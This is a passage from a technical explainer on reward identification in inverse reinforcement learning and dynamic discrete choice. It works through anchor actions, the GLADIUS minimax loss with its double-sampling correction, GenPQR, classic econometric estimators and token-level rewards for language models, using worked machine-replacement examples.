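log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β ( E[ v(s') | s, a ] − E[ v(s') | s, b ] ).

Each choice now reveals how the agent values the possible next states. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits the policy exactly when some v satisfies all of these equations. That reward is unique up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have, in each state, the same expected next value under every action.

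The machine owner's choices fail the first test. The choices in the good state require V(good) − V(worn) to be log(0.2/0.8)/0.45 = −3.08, while those in the worn state require it to be log(0.6/0.4)/0.9 = 0.45. No state-only reward can produce both sets of choices. This is expected if replacement costs money, because the reward then depends on the action as well as the state.

Fitting a state-only reward when the true reward depends on the action can produce a badly wrong reward and policy. EconIRL's *Identification Boundary* reports a simulated test of this case. The fitted reward failed all eight numerical checks, and the resulting policy was 0.40 from the correct one in total variation distance, which means it put 40 percentage points of probability on the wrong actions.

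The second test has a more intuitive form when transitions are deterministic or when the actions are varied enough to separate all the possible next states. Two states are linked if the agent could move to either of them from the same state. In these cases, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The alternating groups of states in the previous section fail this test too, because no state leads to both groups.

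### A known last period

As the previous section described, decisions in a known last period isolate immediate rewards if the analyst knows what each state is worth at the end. The exact result of Cao and colleagues also places two conditions on the agent's movements. First, the agent must be able to be in any state when it makes its last decision. Second, each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and n of these lists must be linearly independent.

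Two decisions are enough for the machine. If it starts out good, keeping it first gives 1.45 expected discounted visits to the good state and 0.45 to the worn state over the two decisions. Replacing it first gives 1.9 and 0. These two lists of visits are linearly independent.

Larger problems need longer horizons. When transitions are deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough, where d is the number of moves needed to reach the most distant state. But if the machine has an unknown resale value, the last decision reflects both that value and the immediate reward. If the reward can change from month to month, v can again be chosen freely.

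### Rewards built from known features

Econometric models often write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as mileage and an indicator for replacement, and estimate the weights. By the theorem on shaping, two such rewards fit the same policy only if their difference is a shaping term. The reward is therefore unique exactly when no nonzero weighted sum of the features is a shaping term.

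Suppose a bus's monthly running cost is proportional to its mileage and a replacement always costs R, but the analyst knows neither R nor the slope. Any two rewards of this form that fit Zurcher's policy differ by Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s') | s,a] for some Φ. When Zurcher replaces the engine, this difference is the same at every mileage because each reward has a fixed replacement cost. The expectation is also the same at every mileage because replacement restarts the count. Φ must therefore be constant, so the two rewards differ by the same constant whether Zurcher replaces the engine or keeps it. At zero mileage both running costs are zero, so that constant is zero and the rewards are identical. Rust's figure of $8,000 can convert the estimated costs into dollars, but it isn't needed to make the reward unique.

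For the machine, the equivalent form is that keeping a good machine costs nothing, keeping a worn one costs c, and replacing either costs R. The owner's policy gives c = 1.30 and R = 1.88. These are the anchored rewards with 3.12 added to each, so the reward is again unique mostly because we assume that replacement costs the same in both states. If good machines had an unknown trade-in value, the four equations would have one weight too many to determine, and many rewards would fit.

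Features can also help where several agents are not enough. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest, with 400 combinations of capital and productivity. Productivity changes on its own, so no number of firms determines an unrestricted reward. Two firms facing shocks of different size gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. A bonus that depends only on productivity accounts for 19 of the missing 247 dimensions. The rest presumably remain because the two environments were so alike. They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the two firms determined all three weights exactly. The reward was not left uncertain by a constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

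EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* cautions that if analysts recover a reward function first and look for weights afterwards, the chosen features must be able to express the recovered differences between actions. Otherwise there may be a unique reward function but no weights that reproduce it.

### When is a convention enough?

Setting the reward of an anchor action to zero can be an assumption or a convention. It is an assumption if the analyst believes the reward really is zero, or at least the same in every state, and it then rules out other rewards as false. As a convention, it only selects one of the rewards that fit the policy, much as a least-squares criterion would. The calculation is the same either way. Kang and colleagues note that any anchor action with any assumed reward will do if the aim is only to find some reward compatible with the policy.

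The table compares the convention of setting the reward of keeping the machine to zero with the assumption that replacing it costs 5. The convention may seem natural because nothing happens when the machine is kept. Each entry gives the good state first and the worn state second.

| | Replacing costs 5 | Keeping gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping | −3.12, −4.42 | 0, 0 |
| Reward for replacing | −5, −5 | −0.82, 1.54 |
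| Value of the state | −33.91, −35.00 | 7.90, 9.16 |
| Keeping rates, as recorded | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% |
| Keeping rates if replacing costs 1 more | 90%, 56% | 90%, 56% |
| Keeping rates if kept machines stop wearing out | 87%, 28% | 69%, 57% |

Under the convention, a worn machine is worth more than a good one, and the owner enjoys replacing machines. This is an absurd description of the owner, but it does no harm as long as the environment stays the same.

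The convention is also enough to predict the effect of a surcharge on replacement. Suppose r̃ is r plus a shaping term. Adding a known amount Δ(s,a) to both gives r̃ + Δ, which is r + Δ plus the same shaping term, so the two new rewards lead to the same policy. The same reasoning covers a ban on one of the actions. Kang and colleagues are therefore too strong in writing that counterfactual analysis is impossible when the reward is known only up to policy-preserving changes, since additive changes of known size are among the most common counterfactuals. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out more generally that some counterfactual predictions can be unique even when the reward is not, and they work out conditions for a broad class of them.

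A convention can fail when the change is proportional. Under the assumption in the first column, doubling the replacement cost subtracts another 5, but under the convention it doubles a benefit for worn machines. A convention also fails in general when the transition probabilities change. EconIRL explains that the shaping term that made two rewards equivalent was computed from the old transitions and generally does not match the one for the new transitions. In the last row of the table, machines no longer wear out, so owners should be more willing to keep good machines and to replace worn ones, but the convention predicts the opposite.

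Even so, finding the optimal policy in a new environment doesn't always require the true reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two experts gives the optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. This means that adding the third environment's equations must raise the rank by exactly n.

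Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 cells with wind from varying directions, which gives 400 states. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the reward is never unique. Adding experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, narrowed the set of compatible rewards until there were four experts, and adding more didn't narrow it further. A reward fitted to those four experts produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

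## How does the Bellman equation enter the loss, and why is there an inner maximisation?

The anchor calculation uses the policy π to find the differences between Q-values, then uses the Bellman equation at the anchor action to find their level. It needs both π and the transition probabilities P. For a machine with two states, an analyst can estimate both by counting rows in the data, but this fails when the state consists of fifty variables, because hardly any state occurs twice. Kang and colleagues therefore turn the two steps into two terms of a single loss and minimise it over Q.

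### A loss with two terms

For a candidate Q, write π_Q for its softmax policy and V_Q(s) for its log-sum in state s. The expected risk is

R(Q) = E[ −log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a_s} ( r(s,a_s) + β E[V_Q(s') | s, a_s] − Q(s,a_s) )² ].

The outer expectation is over the states and actions the agent produces. The indicator 1{a = a_s} equals 1 when the agent took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the square is the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation after averaging over the next state. The loss includes this error only at the anchor action, because the analyst doesn't know the rewards for other actions. For any other action, some reward would satisfy the equation whatever Q is, so the equation can't be used to detect a wrong Q.

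The true Q minimises both terms. Its softmax is the agent's policy, which gives the lowest possible negative log-likelihood, m, and its squared Bellman error is zero. The minimum risk is therefore m. Any other candidate with risk m must also have a likelihood term of m and a Bellman term of zero, because neither term can be lower. It therefore reproduces the agent's policy and satisfies the Bellman equation at the anchor action. By the anchor theorem, only the true Q does both in the states the agent visits.

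The machine example from the previous sections shows what the second term adds. Replacement costs 5 and is the anchor action. In the long run, 12% of the rows are replacements of a good machine and 24% are replacements of a worn one. The table gives the risk for three sets of state values, all of which reproduce the owner's behaviour exactly.

| Value of good, worn | Likelihood term | Bellman error when replacing good, worn | Bellman term | Risk |
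|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.57 | −3.39, −4.49 | 6.22 | 6.79 |
| 10, 5 | 0.57 | −4.39, −0.49 | 2.37 | 2.94 |
| −33.91, −35.00 | 0.57 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the first row, for example, replacing a good machine has a Q-value of log 0.2 = −1.61, but the other side of the Bellman equation is −5 + 0.9 × 0 = −5. The likelihood is the same for all three rows, so the Bellman term is needed to select the last.

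Kang and colleagues add the two terms without a weight. With unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the true Q, multiplying the Bellman term by any positive number does not change the minimiser. If the class does not contain the true Q, the two terms may have no minimiser in common. Minimising the sum then gives a compromise between them that depends on the weight.

### Why one observed next state is not enough

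The Bellman error contains an average over next states, but each row records only one. The natural substitute is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which uses the next state that actually occurred:

δ = r(s,a_s) + β V_Q(s') − Q(s,a_s).

Averaged over next states, δ equals the Bellman error, so a single row gives an unbiased estimate of it. But the loss needs the square. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, and only V_Q(s') varies with the next state, so

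E[ δ² | s, a_s ] = (Bellman error)² + β² Var( V_Q(s') | s, a_s ).

Suppose the reward is 1, β is 0.9, and the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct Q is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and its Bellman error is 0. The TD error is 1 + 0 − 5.5 = −4.5 in half of the rows and 1 + 9 − 5.5 = 4.5 in the other half. Its square is always 20.25, which is β² = 0.81 times 25, the variance of the next state's value. Adding more rows would not bring the average squared TD error closer to 0.

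The extra variance is called the double-sampling bias, after the remedy of drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying their TD errors. In the example, the product is 20.25 when the two next states agree and −20.25 when they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 0, which is the correct value. An analyst with a simulator can make the second draw. Long records of the two-state machine also contain thousands of pairs of next states for the same state and action, so Kang's claim that fixed records never contain such pairs is right for continuous states but too strong in general.

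### What the bias does to the estimate

The variance depends on Q, so it does more than add a constant to the loss. Assigning more similar values to the possible next states can lower the variance, even if those values are wrong.

A small example shows the size of the effect. There is only one action, so V and Q are the same thing. A start state pays 1 and leads equally often to two end states, which pay 0 and 10 and end the record. The analyst knows all three payments and fits a value q to the start state and values u and w to the end states. Each end state occurs half as often as the start state. With unlimited data, the loss built from squared TD errors is therefore

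½(1 + 0.9u − q)² + ½(1 + 0.9w − q)² + ½u² + ½(w − 10)².

The best q is 1 + 0.9(u + w)/2, which reduces the first two terms to 0.81(w − u)²/4. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and w to zero gives

u = 0.405(w − u) and 10 − w = 0.405(w − u).

Adding these equations gives 10 − (w − u) = 0.81(w − u), so w − u = 10/1.81 = 5.52. The fitted values are u = 2.24 and w = 7.76 instead of 0 and 10. Their loss is 11.19, while the true values have a loss of 20.25, so the error comes from the objective rather than the minimisation.

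The start state's value is still correct, at 5.5, because the two errors cancel in the average, but the values of the states that follow are wrong. If an end state offered other actions, the likelihood would fix their Q-values relative to the anchor action's, so an error in the anchor's Q-value would carry over to all of them and to the rewards computed from them. The likelihood term wouldn't correct this error, because it stays the same when all of a state's Q-values shift by the same amount.

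### From a square to a regression

Squaring causes trouble because the averaging has to come first. The remedy is to replace the square with an expression that is linear in the quantity to be averaged. For any number x,

x² = max over h of ( 2xh − h² ),

because x² − (2xh − h²) = (x − h)², which is never negative and is zero at h = x.

Let x be the Bellman error, which is the average of δ over next states. Because 2xh − h² is linear in x, it equals the average of 2δh − h² over next states, as long as h does not depend on which next state occurred. One next state per row is therefore enough to estimate it without bias.

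The best h is the Bellman error itself, and its only unknown part is the expected next-state value. So it is convenient to write

h = r + βζ − Q,

where ζ(s,a), the auxiliary function, is an estimate of that expected value. (In the main text of their paper, Kang and colleagues omit β from this substitution; their appendix includes it.) Subtracting h from δ leaves β(V_Q(s') − ζ). Since 2δh − h² is the same as δ² − (δ − h)², the result is

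(Bellman error)² = max over ζ of E[ δ² − β²( V_Q(s') − ζ )² | s, a ].

In the first example, ζ = 5 gives 20.25 − 0.81 × 25 = 0, the correct squared Bellman error. With ζ = 6, the average squared distance to 0 and 10 rises to 26, and the expression falls to 20.25 − 21.06 = −0.81. In general, a wrong ζ makes the expression too low by β² times the squared error in ζ. The analyst must therefore maximise over ζ while minimising over Q, because minimising over both would drive ζ as far from its correct value as possible.

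Putting this into the expected risk gives the minimax loss:

min over Q, max over ζ of E[ −log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a_s} { ( r(s,a) + β V_Q(s') − Q(s,a) )² − β² ( V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a) )² } ].

An analyst can compute every part of the corresponding empirical risk from the rows, the discount factor, the known anchor rewards and the two candidate functions.

Maximising over ζ amounts to minimising the sum of ( V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a) )² over the rows, which is an ordinary least-squares regression of the next state's value on the current state and action. Take the machine with its correct values. Among the rows in which the owner keeps a good machine, half have a next-state value of −33.906 and half have −35.004. The regression returns their average, −34.455, which the previous section computed from P. The reward formula then becomes

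r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β ζ(s,a),

which gives the same reward as before for keeping a good machine, −3.12, but without P.

This formula explains why Kang and colleagues fit ζ to all the rows, even though the Bellman term uses only the anchor-action rows. As EconIRL's *GLADIUS and ERM* explains, the anchor-action rows fix the level of Q, but computing the reward of any other action requires the expected next-state value after that action. If ζ can be any function, fitting it to the other rows does not change its values at the anchor action.

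If Q and ζ are tables and every state has rows for every action, ζ(s,a) is the average over matching rows, and minimising the loss gives the same result as the anchor calculation with observed frequencies in place of π and P. The loss therefore has an advantage only in large problems. Kang and colleagues describe a simulation in which ten extra variables with 20 values each produce about 10¹³ states. A general transition model would need a probability distribution over all of them for each state and action, whereas ζ is a single number for each state and action. A neural network can estimate ζ by averaging over similar states, provided it does not memorise the next-state value in every row, which would make the correction zero and bring back the bias.

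The correction also changes how each row updates Q during training. Under the squared TD error, the derivative with respect to V_Q(s') is 2βδ. At the true values in the example, this is −8.1 when the next state is worth 0 and +8.1 when it is worth 10, so gradient descent raises the low value and lowers the high one. Subtracting the second square changes the derivative to 2βδ − 2β²(V_Q(s') − ζ), which equals 2βh. At the true values with ζ = 5, h is zero, so gradient descent leaves both values unchanged.

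Kang and colleagues call the device the "bi-conjugate trick", after the convex conjugate, an operation that returns the square when applied to it twice. They credit it to Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, who used it in 2008 to learn policies from a single recorded path, and to Dai and colleagues, whose 2018 algorithm is called SBEED. Both groups worked on ordinary reinforcement learning, where the records include the rewards, so the Bellman error can be computed at every action. The inverse problem lacks those rewards, so Kang and colleagues use the Bellman error only at the anchor action and rely on the likelihood for the other actions.

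### The agent's maximisation and the analyst's

The agent also solves a maximisation when it chooses its action probabilities, which is easy to confuse with the one over ζ. The log-sum formula already gives the solution to the agent's problem, so the agent's maximisation does not appear in the loss. The analyst performs the maximisation over ζ to estimate an average over next states. It gives no information about what the agent wants or how well the agent chooses.

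The agent's maximisation over actions and the analyst's need for ζ can each occur without the other. In the example with two end states, the agent has only one action and so nothing to maximise, but the squared TD error is still biased and the analyst needs ζ. In a maze where the result of every move is certain, the agent chooses between actions at each junction, but the analyst doesn't need ζ because there is no average to estimate.

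### The algorithm, step by step

GLADIUS, the algorithm of Kang and colleagues, stands for Gradient-based Learning with Ascent-Descent for Inverse Utility learning from Samples. It represents Q and ζ by two functions with adjustable parameters, usually neural networks, and improves them in turn:

1. Give both networks initial parameters.
2. Draw two batches of rows (s, a, s') from the records.
3. For each row of one batch, compute V_Q(s') as the log-sum of the current Q-values in the next state.
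4. Hold Q fixed and change the parameters of ζ by a small step that reduces the sum of ( V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a) )². This is the ascent step, since a smaller regression error means a larger minimax loss.
5. Hold ζ fixed. For every row of the other batch, compute −log π_Q(a|s). For rows with the anchor action, add the squared TD error and subtract β²( V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a) )².
6. Change the parameters of Q by a small step that reduces the total. This is the descent step. Its gradient takes into account that V_Q(s') also depends on Q.
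7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a set number of times.
8. Return the reward estimate r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a).

The batches only save memory and computation, so the analyst could use all the rows each time instead. The algorithm never solves the Bellman equation for a trial reward or simulates trajectories.

The steps for Q have to be small. EconIRL writes each of the two updates as a complete minimisation with the other function held fixed. This works for ζ, but for Q the minimum may not exist. Suppose we add a number c to every Q-value. The policy stays the same, every TD error falls by (1 − β)c, and V_Q(s') − ζ rises by c. For large c, the corrected term in each anchor row therefore behaves like

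[ (1 − β)² − β² ] c² = (1 − 2β) c².

With β = 0.9 this is −0.8c², so if ζ stays fixed, the loss falls without limit as c grows. If ζ also rises by c, the same shift correctly adds about 0.01c² to the loss. So ζ has to track Q during training. The small coefficient also means that the loss only weakly constrains the common level of all the Q-values when β is close to 1.

### When the next state is certain

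If each action in each state always leads to the same next state, V_Q(s') has no variance and the TD error is the Bellman error. The best ζ equals V_Q(s') exactly, so the subtracted term is zero and ζ drops out of the loss. What remains is

min over Q of (1/N) Σᵢ [ −log π_Q(aᵢ|sᵢ) + 1{aᵢ = a_s} ( r(sᵢ,aᵢ) + β V_Q(sᵢ') − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) )² ],

where a_s is the anchor action in state sᵢ. Kang and colleagues minimise this by ordinary gradient descent with one network. The reward estimate becomes r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βV_Q(s').

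Only the anchor action's result has to be certain for ζ to drop out of the loss, because the loss squares the TD error only for that action. The bus problem meets this condition because Kang takes replacement as the anchor action, and a replacement always restarts the mileage count. The squared TD error is then unbiased for every candidate Q, even though the mileage after a month of ordinary running is random. The analyst still needs ζ to compute the reward of keeping an engine, but could fit it once, after estimating Q.

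This limits what the bus simulations of Kang and colleagues can show about the correction. In their harder version, the state also contains up to 100 irrelevant variables, which the simulation redraws at random each month. A candidate Q that depends on these variables gives V_Q(s') some variance after a replacement. The true Q does not depend on them, so the variance is zero and the true Q minimises all three terms. By the argument about shared minimisers, the true Q is therefore also the only minimiser of the uncorrected loss. With enough data, both losses should give the same answer in these simulations. A test of the correction would need an anchor action that leads to next states with different values.

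### Text generation

Text generation is a large-scale example of deterministic transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The next state is that text with the token appended. An end-of-text token leads to a state that never changes again. The transitions are "deterministic and known", but the reward is missing. All the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. But if a user's reply or a search result enters the text, the next state is uncertain and ζ is needed again.

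Doing without ζ saves a lot of memory when the model is a language model. *ShiQ* (2025) treats the scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens as Q-values and fits them to the Bellman equation. It rejects a design with a third network because even small language models have billions of parameters, and fine-tuning already keeps the learned model and a reference model in memory. However, ShiQ takes the reward as given, so it solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem rather than the inverse one.

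Other work does infer rewards from demonstrations. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for every token from expert trajectories. It needs no reward labels, which would take much human effort or a compute-intensive search to produce. Its stated goal is a reward from the same family as the one that trained the expert. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, also treats learning from demonstrations as inverse reinforcement learning. It describes an algorithm that trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own texts, while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. This is also a minimax problem, but the maximisation is over the reward and does not remove a sampling bias.

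*Beyond Imitation* (2025) connects rewards to the standard way of training on demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the negative log-likelihood of each token. It proves that without discounting this is equivalent to a reduced form of the objective in IQ-Learn, an earlier method for inferring Q-functions. The formulas above show how much reward information the likelihood contains in this setting. When transitions are certain, the reward of a token is

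r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β V(s').

Set β to 1, limit the length of the text so that the values remain finite, and let the value after the end of the text be zero. If we add up the rewards of all the tokens in an answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

total reward = log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

All answers to one prompt share the same V(prompt), so the likelihood alone determines how much more reward one complete answer to that prompt earns than another. It does not determine how the total is divided among the tokens, or how answers to different prompts compare.

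An anchor action would settle both. The end-of-text token is a natural candidate because it is available in every state and has no later consequences. If stopping at state s earns a known reward g(s), then Q(s, stop) = g(s), and the softmax formula gives

V(s) = g(s) − log π(stop|s).

There is no equation left to solve, but the inferred rewards depend on the choice of g, the reward for stopping. Suppose a demonstrator stops with probability 0.001 just before the last word of an answer and 0.5 just after it, and chooses that last word with probability 0.9. If the reward for stopping is 0 everywhere, the values before and after the word are 6.91 and 0.69, and the word's reward is −0.11 + 6.91 − 0.69 = 6.11. If stopping before the word instead has a reward of −6, the value before the word falls to 0.91 and the word's reward falls to 0.11. Both choices of g fit the demonstrations equally well,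 so the demonstrations can't show whether the demonstrator values the last word or dislikes leaving an answer unfinished.

For problems with checkable answers, such as many in mathematics, g(s) could be a checker's score for the text so far. This is a substantive assumption about what the demonstrator values and how much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* points out that text generation usually has no external test comparable to winning a game, so such anchors would cover only some tasks. Stopping is also a statistically poor anchor in the middle of a sentence, because a demonstrator almost never chooses it there.

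*Beyond Imitation* instead constructs its token rewards from shaping theory and a chosen baseline, then trains the model further on rewards measured relative to that baseline. Such a choice is a convention, which may be enough for the purpose. One reason *rePIRL* gives for learning a reward is that it can be combined with other rewards in later training. A convention is enough for this, as it was for the surcharge on replacing a machine, provided the discount factor and entropy weight stay the same. Reading a particular token's reward as a measure of what the demonstrator valued at that point would still require an anchor whose reward we have reason to believe.

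## How do other methods handle the Bellman equation?

GLADIUS allows violations of the Bellman equation during training and penalises them at the anchor action. Rust solved the equation again for every reward he tried, and later econometricians found ways to solve it only once. A newer group of methods fits the policy by classification, then solves the linear equation that remains by regression. Methods that match the agent's behaviour without any known reward cannot use the equation to find the level of Q.

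### Solving it for every candidate reward

Rust's method, the nested fixed point, needs a reward with a few parameters θ, such as the slope of the running cost and the price of a replacement. It also needs the transition probabilities, which Rust estimated beforehand from the odometer readings. The search then has four steps:

1. Choose a trial θ.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that reward by updating Q until it stops changing.
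3. Compute the softmax policy and the likelihood of the recorded choices.
4. Change θ so that the likelihood rises, and return to step 2.

If the reward has the assumed form and the search finds the highest likelihood, the error in θ shrinks like 1/√N with N rows. Step 2 takes the most computation. Each update multiplies the error in Q by β, and Rust used a monthly β of 0.9999, so making the error ten times smaller can take 23,000 updates. He therefore switched to Newton's method near the solution. Even with this change, the method must compute a value for every state, which is impossible with 10¹³ states.

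Zeng and colleagues (2023) adapt the idea to larger problems with maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. They fit a transition model to the rows, then alternate between improving a policy inside that model and adjusting the reward. Kang and colleagues point out that the proof of global convergence covers only linear rewards, meaning weighted sums of known features.

A short calculation shows why linear rewards are easier. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[V(s') | s,a], the values cancel along a trajectory, as they did for shaping. If step t has weight βᵗ, the expected log-likelihood of a reward r is

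E[ Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[ V_r(s₀) ],

where the first expectation is over the recorded agent's behaviour and V_r is the optimal value under r. The first term is linear in r. V_r(s₀) is the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward plus entropy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The whole expression is therefore concave in r. With a linear reward it is also concave in the weights, so every local maximum is global. A neural network's reward is not linear in its parameters, and the argument fails.

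The derivative of this expression with respect to r(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which the recorded agent takes a in s, minus the same frequency under the fitted policy. Maximising the likelihood over unrestricted rewards therefore amounts to matching the two frequencies, and IQ-Learn starts from this matching problem.

### Imposing it as a constraint

In 2012, Su and Judd proposed having the solver choose θ and Q together, maximising the likelihood subject to the soft Bellman equation for every state and action. The equation only has to hold at the end of the search, so the solver never computes an exact Q for a bad θ. It reaches the same estimate as the nested fixed point method, usually much faster.

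Kang and colleagues describe this method as a linear program, but the log-sum term makes the soft Bellman equation nonlinear. The method also requires the transition probabilities P, and the number of constraints grows with the number of states. GLADIUS replaces the constraints with a penalty, which is better suited to sampled data.

### Estimating the choice probabilities first

Hotz and Miller's 1993 method starts by estimating π and P from the records. The value function then satisfies

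V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) { r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + β E[ V(s') | s, a ] }.

This equation is linear in V because the estimated policy has replaced the log-sum. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, V is the sum of the features' expected discounted totals, with the same weights, plus the expected discounted total of −log π. The analyst computes these totals once, often by simulating trajectories, and then finds the weights by ordinary logit regression.

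For buses, the calculation can be even shorter. If an engine is replaced next month, the bus ends up with the same new engine whether or not it was also replaced this month. Everything after that cancels when the analyst compares the two plans, so the analyst needs only one month's probabilities and doesn't have to calculate the whole future. Arcidiacono and Miller call this property finite dependence.

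Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) removed the need for the transition probabilities P. The expected discounted totals of the features and of −log π are value functions with those quantities as observed rewards, so temporal-difference (TD) methods can estimate them directly from the rows. One version repeatedly fits each state's value to the observed reward plus the discounted current estimate at the next state. The other finds a linear function whose TD errors are uncorrelated with the features. It does not square the TD error, so having only one next state per row causes no bias.

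Kang and colleagues cite results showing that repeated regression can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter function class that contains the true function. The guarantee for the uncorrelated-errors version covers only linear value functions.

### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the choice-probability approach to rewards of any form. Its method, GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), also generalises the anchor action. The analyst picks a reference policy μ and assumes that its average reward in each state is known:

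Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If μ always takes the anchor action, this is the usual anchor assumption. The steps are:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the log of its probabilities as an estimate of log π(a|s).
2. Solve q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β E[ Σ_b μ(b|s') q(s',b) | s, a ] for q.
3. Return r(s,a) = q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) q(s,b) + g(s).

The function q is the value of following μ when the reward is log π − g, not the agent's Q-function. Its average under μ in each state is −V(s). For the two-state machine with a replacement cost of 5, q for replacing is 33.91 in the good state and 35.00 in the worn state, the negatives of the values found earlier. For keeping a good machine, q is 35.79, so the reward is 35.79 − 33.91 − 5 = −3.12, as before.

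Step 2 can use fitted Q-evaluation, which starts from q = 0 and improves it iteratively. Each iteration computes the right-hand side of the equation for every row, using the observed next state and the previous q, then regresses these values on the state and action. The regression averages out the randomness of the next state, as happens when GLADIUS fits ζ.

The general form can use average outcomes that are not separated by action. Suppose the machine owner's accounts show the average monthly cost for good and for worn machines (3.50 and 4.77) but do not separate months by action. Setting μ to the owner's policy makes those averages g, and the reward is then unique even if the replacement price is unknown. In a simulation with 20 actions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* combined 2,500 trajectories without rewards with a separate sample of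 states and outcomes without actions. With 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.21, against 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. With only 100, it was no more accurate than the anchor-action estimate.

Earlier researchers treated the problem as classification. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2018)* describes SCIRL, a method by Klein and colleagues that uses each action's Q-value as its classifier score. The Q-function and the reward share one set of feature weights, so training the classifier also gives the reward. Their later method, CSI, added a regression for problems with unknown transitions.

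GenPQR's closest predecessor is DeepPQR, which Geng and colleagues published in 2020. DeepPQR estimates the anchor's Q-values only from the anchor-action rows, while GenPQR trains on every row. DeepPQR also needs another regression for the rewards. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

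### How large can the error be?

The error bound for GenPQR, with each error measured as a root mean square over the recorded states and actions, is

error in r ≤ √C₁ { error in solving for q + ( 1 + β√C₂/(1−β) ) × error in log π }.

C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s). If the agent chooses the anchor at least 1% of the time in every state, C₁ can be as large as 100, which multiplies the bound by 10. C₂ measures how well the states in the records and the states that μ would reach cover each other.

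The last requirement is hard to meet in replacement problems. An owner who always replaces never sees a worn machine, so C₂ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply to our example, or to buses when replacement is the anchor. But the proof also works with a weaker constant, which the paper introduces for its next result. This constant only requires the records to cover the states μ reaches, and it is 8.3 for the machine.

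Even so, the bound is pessimistic. In the earlier example, where the analyst estimates the replacement rate for good machines at 22% instead of 20%, the bound allows a reward error of about 2.3, but the actual error is 0.12.

Fitted Q-evaluation adds a term to the bound that measures how far the regression class is from being complete. A class is complete if it contains the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every q in the class. The statistical errors shrink like 1/√N for classes of fixed size, up to logarithmic factors. The policy part of the bound grows when some actions are very rare, because small errors in small probabilities become large errors in their logs.

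### Is the inner maximisation unnecessary?

GenPQR shows that an analyst can recover the reward without solving a minimax problem. GLADIUS needs the inner maximisation of that problem because it squares the Bellman error. Once a classifier has estimated the policy, the remaining equation is linear, and a regression can average over next states without squaring the unknown function.

Fitted Q-evaluation, the regression method, can fail when the function class is far from complete. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using minimax methods for step 2 to relax this condition. This limitation does not by itself favour GLADIUS, which also requires a form of completeness because its class for ζ must contain the expected next-state value of every candidate Q.

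GLADIUS fits the policy and the values together, but this gains little when the reward is unrestricted, because the Bellman equation then cannot improve the policy estimate. The simpler method therefore has a strong case when a good classifier and a suitable regression class are available. The experiments do not show which method is better, because they do not include GLADIUS. Their transitions are also deterministic except when a trajectory leaves the allowed region, so they hardly test the averaging over next states that distinguishes the two methods.

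### Confidence intervals

An analyst cannot judge how far to trust a particular estimate from an error bound with unknown constants. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) constructs confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the difference in reward between two policies.

For such comparisons they use log π(a|s) as the reward. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, which cancels in a comparison. If the machine starts in good condition, the owner's policy earns a discounted reward of −5.63 under log π, and always replacing earns −16.09. Under the anchored reward the figures are −39.53 and −50. The difference is 10.47 both times, so the comparison needs no anchor, provided β and the transition probabilities are the same as in the records.

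A flexible estimate of π or of the values usually has some bias, and the bias carries over to the answer. van der Laan and colleagues estimate it from the rows and remove it. For the value of a fixed policy, their estimate is the sum of three averages:

- the estimated value of the starting state
- w(s,a) { log π(a|s) + βV(s') − Q(s,a) }
- w(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) w(s,b)

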